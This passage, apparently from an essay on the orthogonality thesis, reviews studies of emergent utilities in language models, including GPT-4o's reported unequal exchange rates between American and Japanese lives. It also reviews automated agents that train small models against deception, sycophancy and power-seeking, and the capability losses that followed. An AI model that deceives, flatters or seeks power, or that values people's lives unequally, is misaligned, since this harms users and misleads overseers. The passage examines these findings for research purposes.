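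The second finding, that more capable models had more similar utilities, matters more for orthogonality. It appears to support diagonality, Taylor's term for the view that goals converge as intelligence rises, but Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the models' utilities are similar because large models learn from overlapping collections of text. Companies also train their assistants to similar standards of conduct. All these models learned from human writing, so they are a tiny and unrepresentative sample of possible minds. Testing whether intelligence itself makes goals converge would require training equally capable models on very different data. If their preferences still converged, that would count more heavily against the strong form.

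Some of the preferences look like goals nobody intended. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They got such rates by fitting a curve, a·ln N + b, to the utility of saving N lives from each country. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate between their lives is e^(d/a), where d is the difference between their values of b. With a = 0.1, a d of only 0.23 gives a rate of ten to one. Small errors in the fitted utilities can therefore cause large differences in the calculated value of a life.

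Gupta and colleagues argue more generally that misalignment research often relies on ambiguous concepts, fragile datasets and too few causal tests. That criticism is reasonable here. Mazeika and colleagues show that they can predict a model's utilities from its internal activity, but not that the activity causes its choices. It is also unclear what it means for a language model to prefer a kayak, since it can't receive one. It may be answering as a person in its training data would. Choices with consequences inside a long task would be better evidence of what the model pursues.

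Mazeika and colleagues also tried to replace a model's preferences. They simulated an assembly of American citizens, using census data for the profiles and language models for the opinions, and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to match its choices. Agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, which removed about two-thirds of the disagreements. The model's tendency to act on its utilities in open-ended questions fell only from 36.6% to 30.0%. Someone who thinks goals are separable can argue that the preferences changed while most of the tendency to act on them remained. But almost a fifth of that tendency was lost, and training towards other preferences might have reduced it more or less. Repeating the experiment with several targets, including strange ones, would test the strong form more directly.

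### Repairing models and keeping them capable

If goal-like behaviour is separable, training should also be able to improve a model's conduct without making it less able. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to do this. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and proposed training methods to reduce ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and power-seeking. They worked on one failure at a time in open models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each attempt could use about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and the agents couldn't copy answers from a stronger model.

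The changes took few resources, and their benefits extended beyond the tests the agents were trying to improve. For all ten failures, the best-scoring method beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers chose for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

But capability didn't stay constant. Chen and colleagues rejected a method only if a model's score on general knowledge, mathematics or instruction-following fell by more than chance could plausibly explain, which with their sample sizes meant a drop of more than roughly 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following got worse in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, and one model lost 10 points in mathematics. They say the check rules out a collapse in capability but doesn't show that capability is unchanged. If each instruction-following score were equally likely to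 rise or fall by chance, all ten would fall only once in 1,024 times. The real probability is higher, because the ten runs used the same test questions and some started from the same model, but noise is still an unlikely explanation.

The loss could mean that conduct and ability share parameters, so that changing one damages the other. Or it could be an ordinary effect of briefly training a small model on anything. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by giving the same models an equal amount of training on neutral examples and, separately, on examples that make the failure worse. The strong form is compatible with a loss that is the same whichever way the models are trained. It would count against the strong form if models lost ten points when trained towards honesty and none when trained towards deception, provided that both goals were equally tractable.

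When the agents improved a model's score on only one test of a failure, the improvement didn't generalize. In emergent misalignment, by contrast, a few thousand examples of bad advice in one field can change a model's answers on many subjects. Good conduct may be harder to spread than bad, but the two kinds of experiment used different models and methods. A fair comparison would train one model on matched sets of good and bad examples.

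Fixing one failure may also make another worse, so in a separate experiment Chen and colleagues had an agent address all ten together in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The agent, which ran on the slightly less capable Claude Sonnet 5, produced about 2,400 training examples that brought the model's score in simulated conversations to 65%. The released version, after Anthropic's full training, scored 72%. The early version had already learned from some examples relevant to alignment, so the new ones may have strengthened a character it already partly had. Repeating the experiment on a model without that earlier training would show how much the result depended on it, given how few new examples the agent used.
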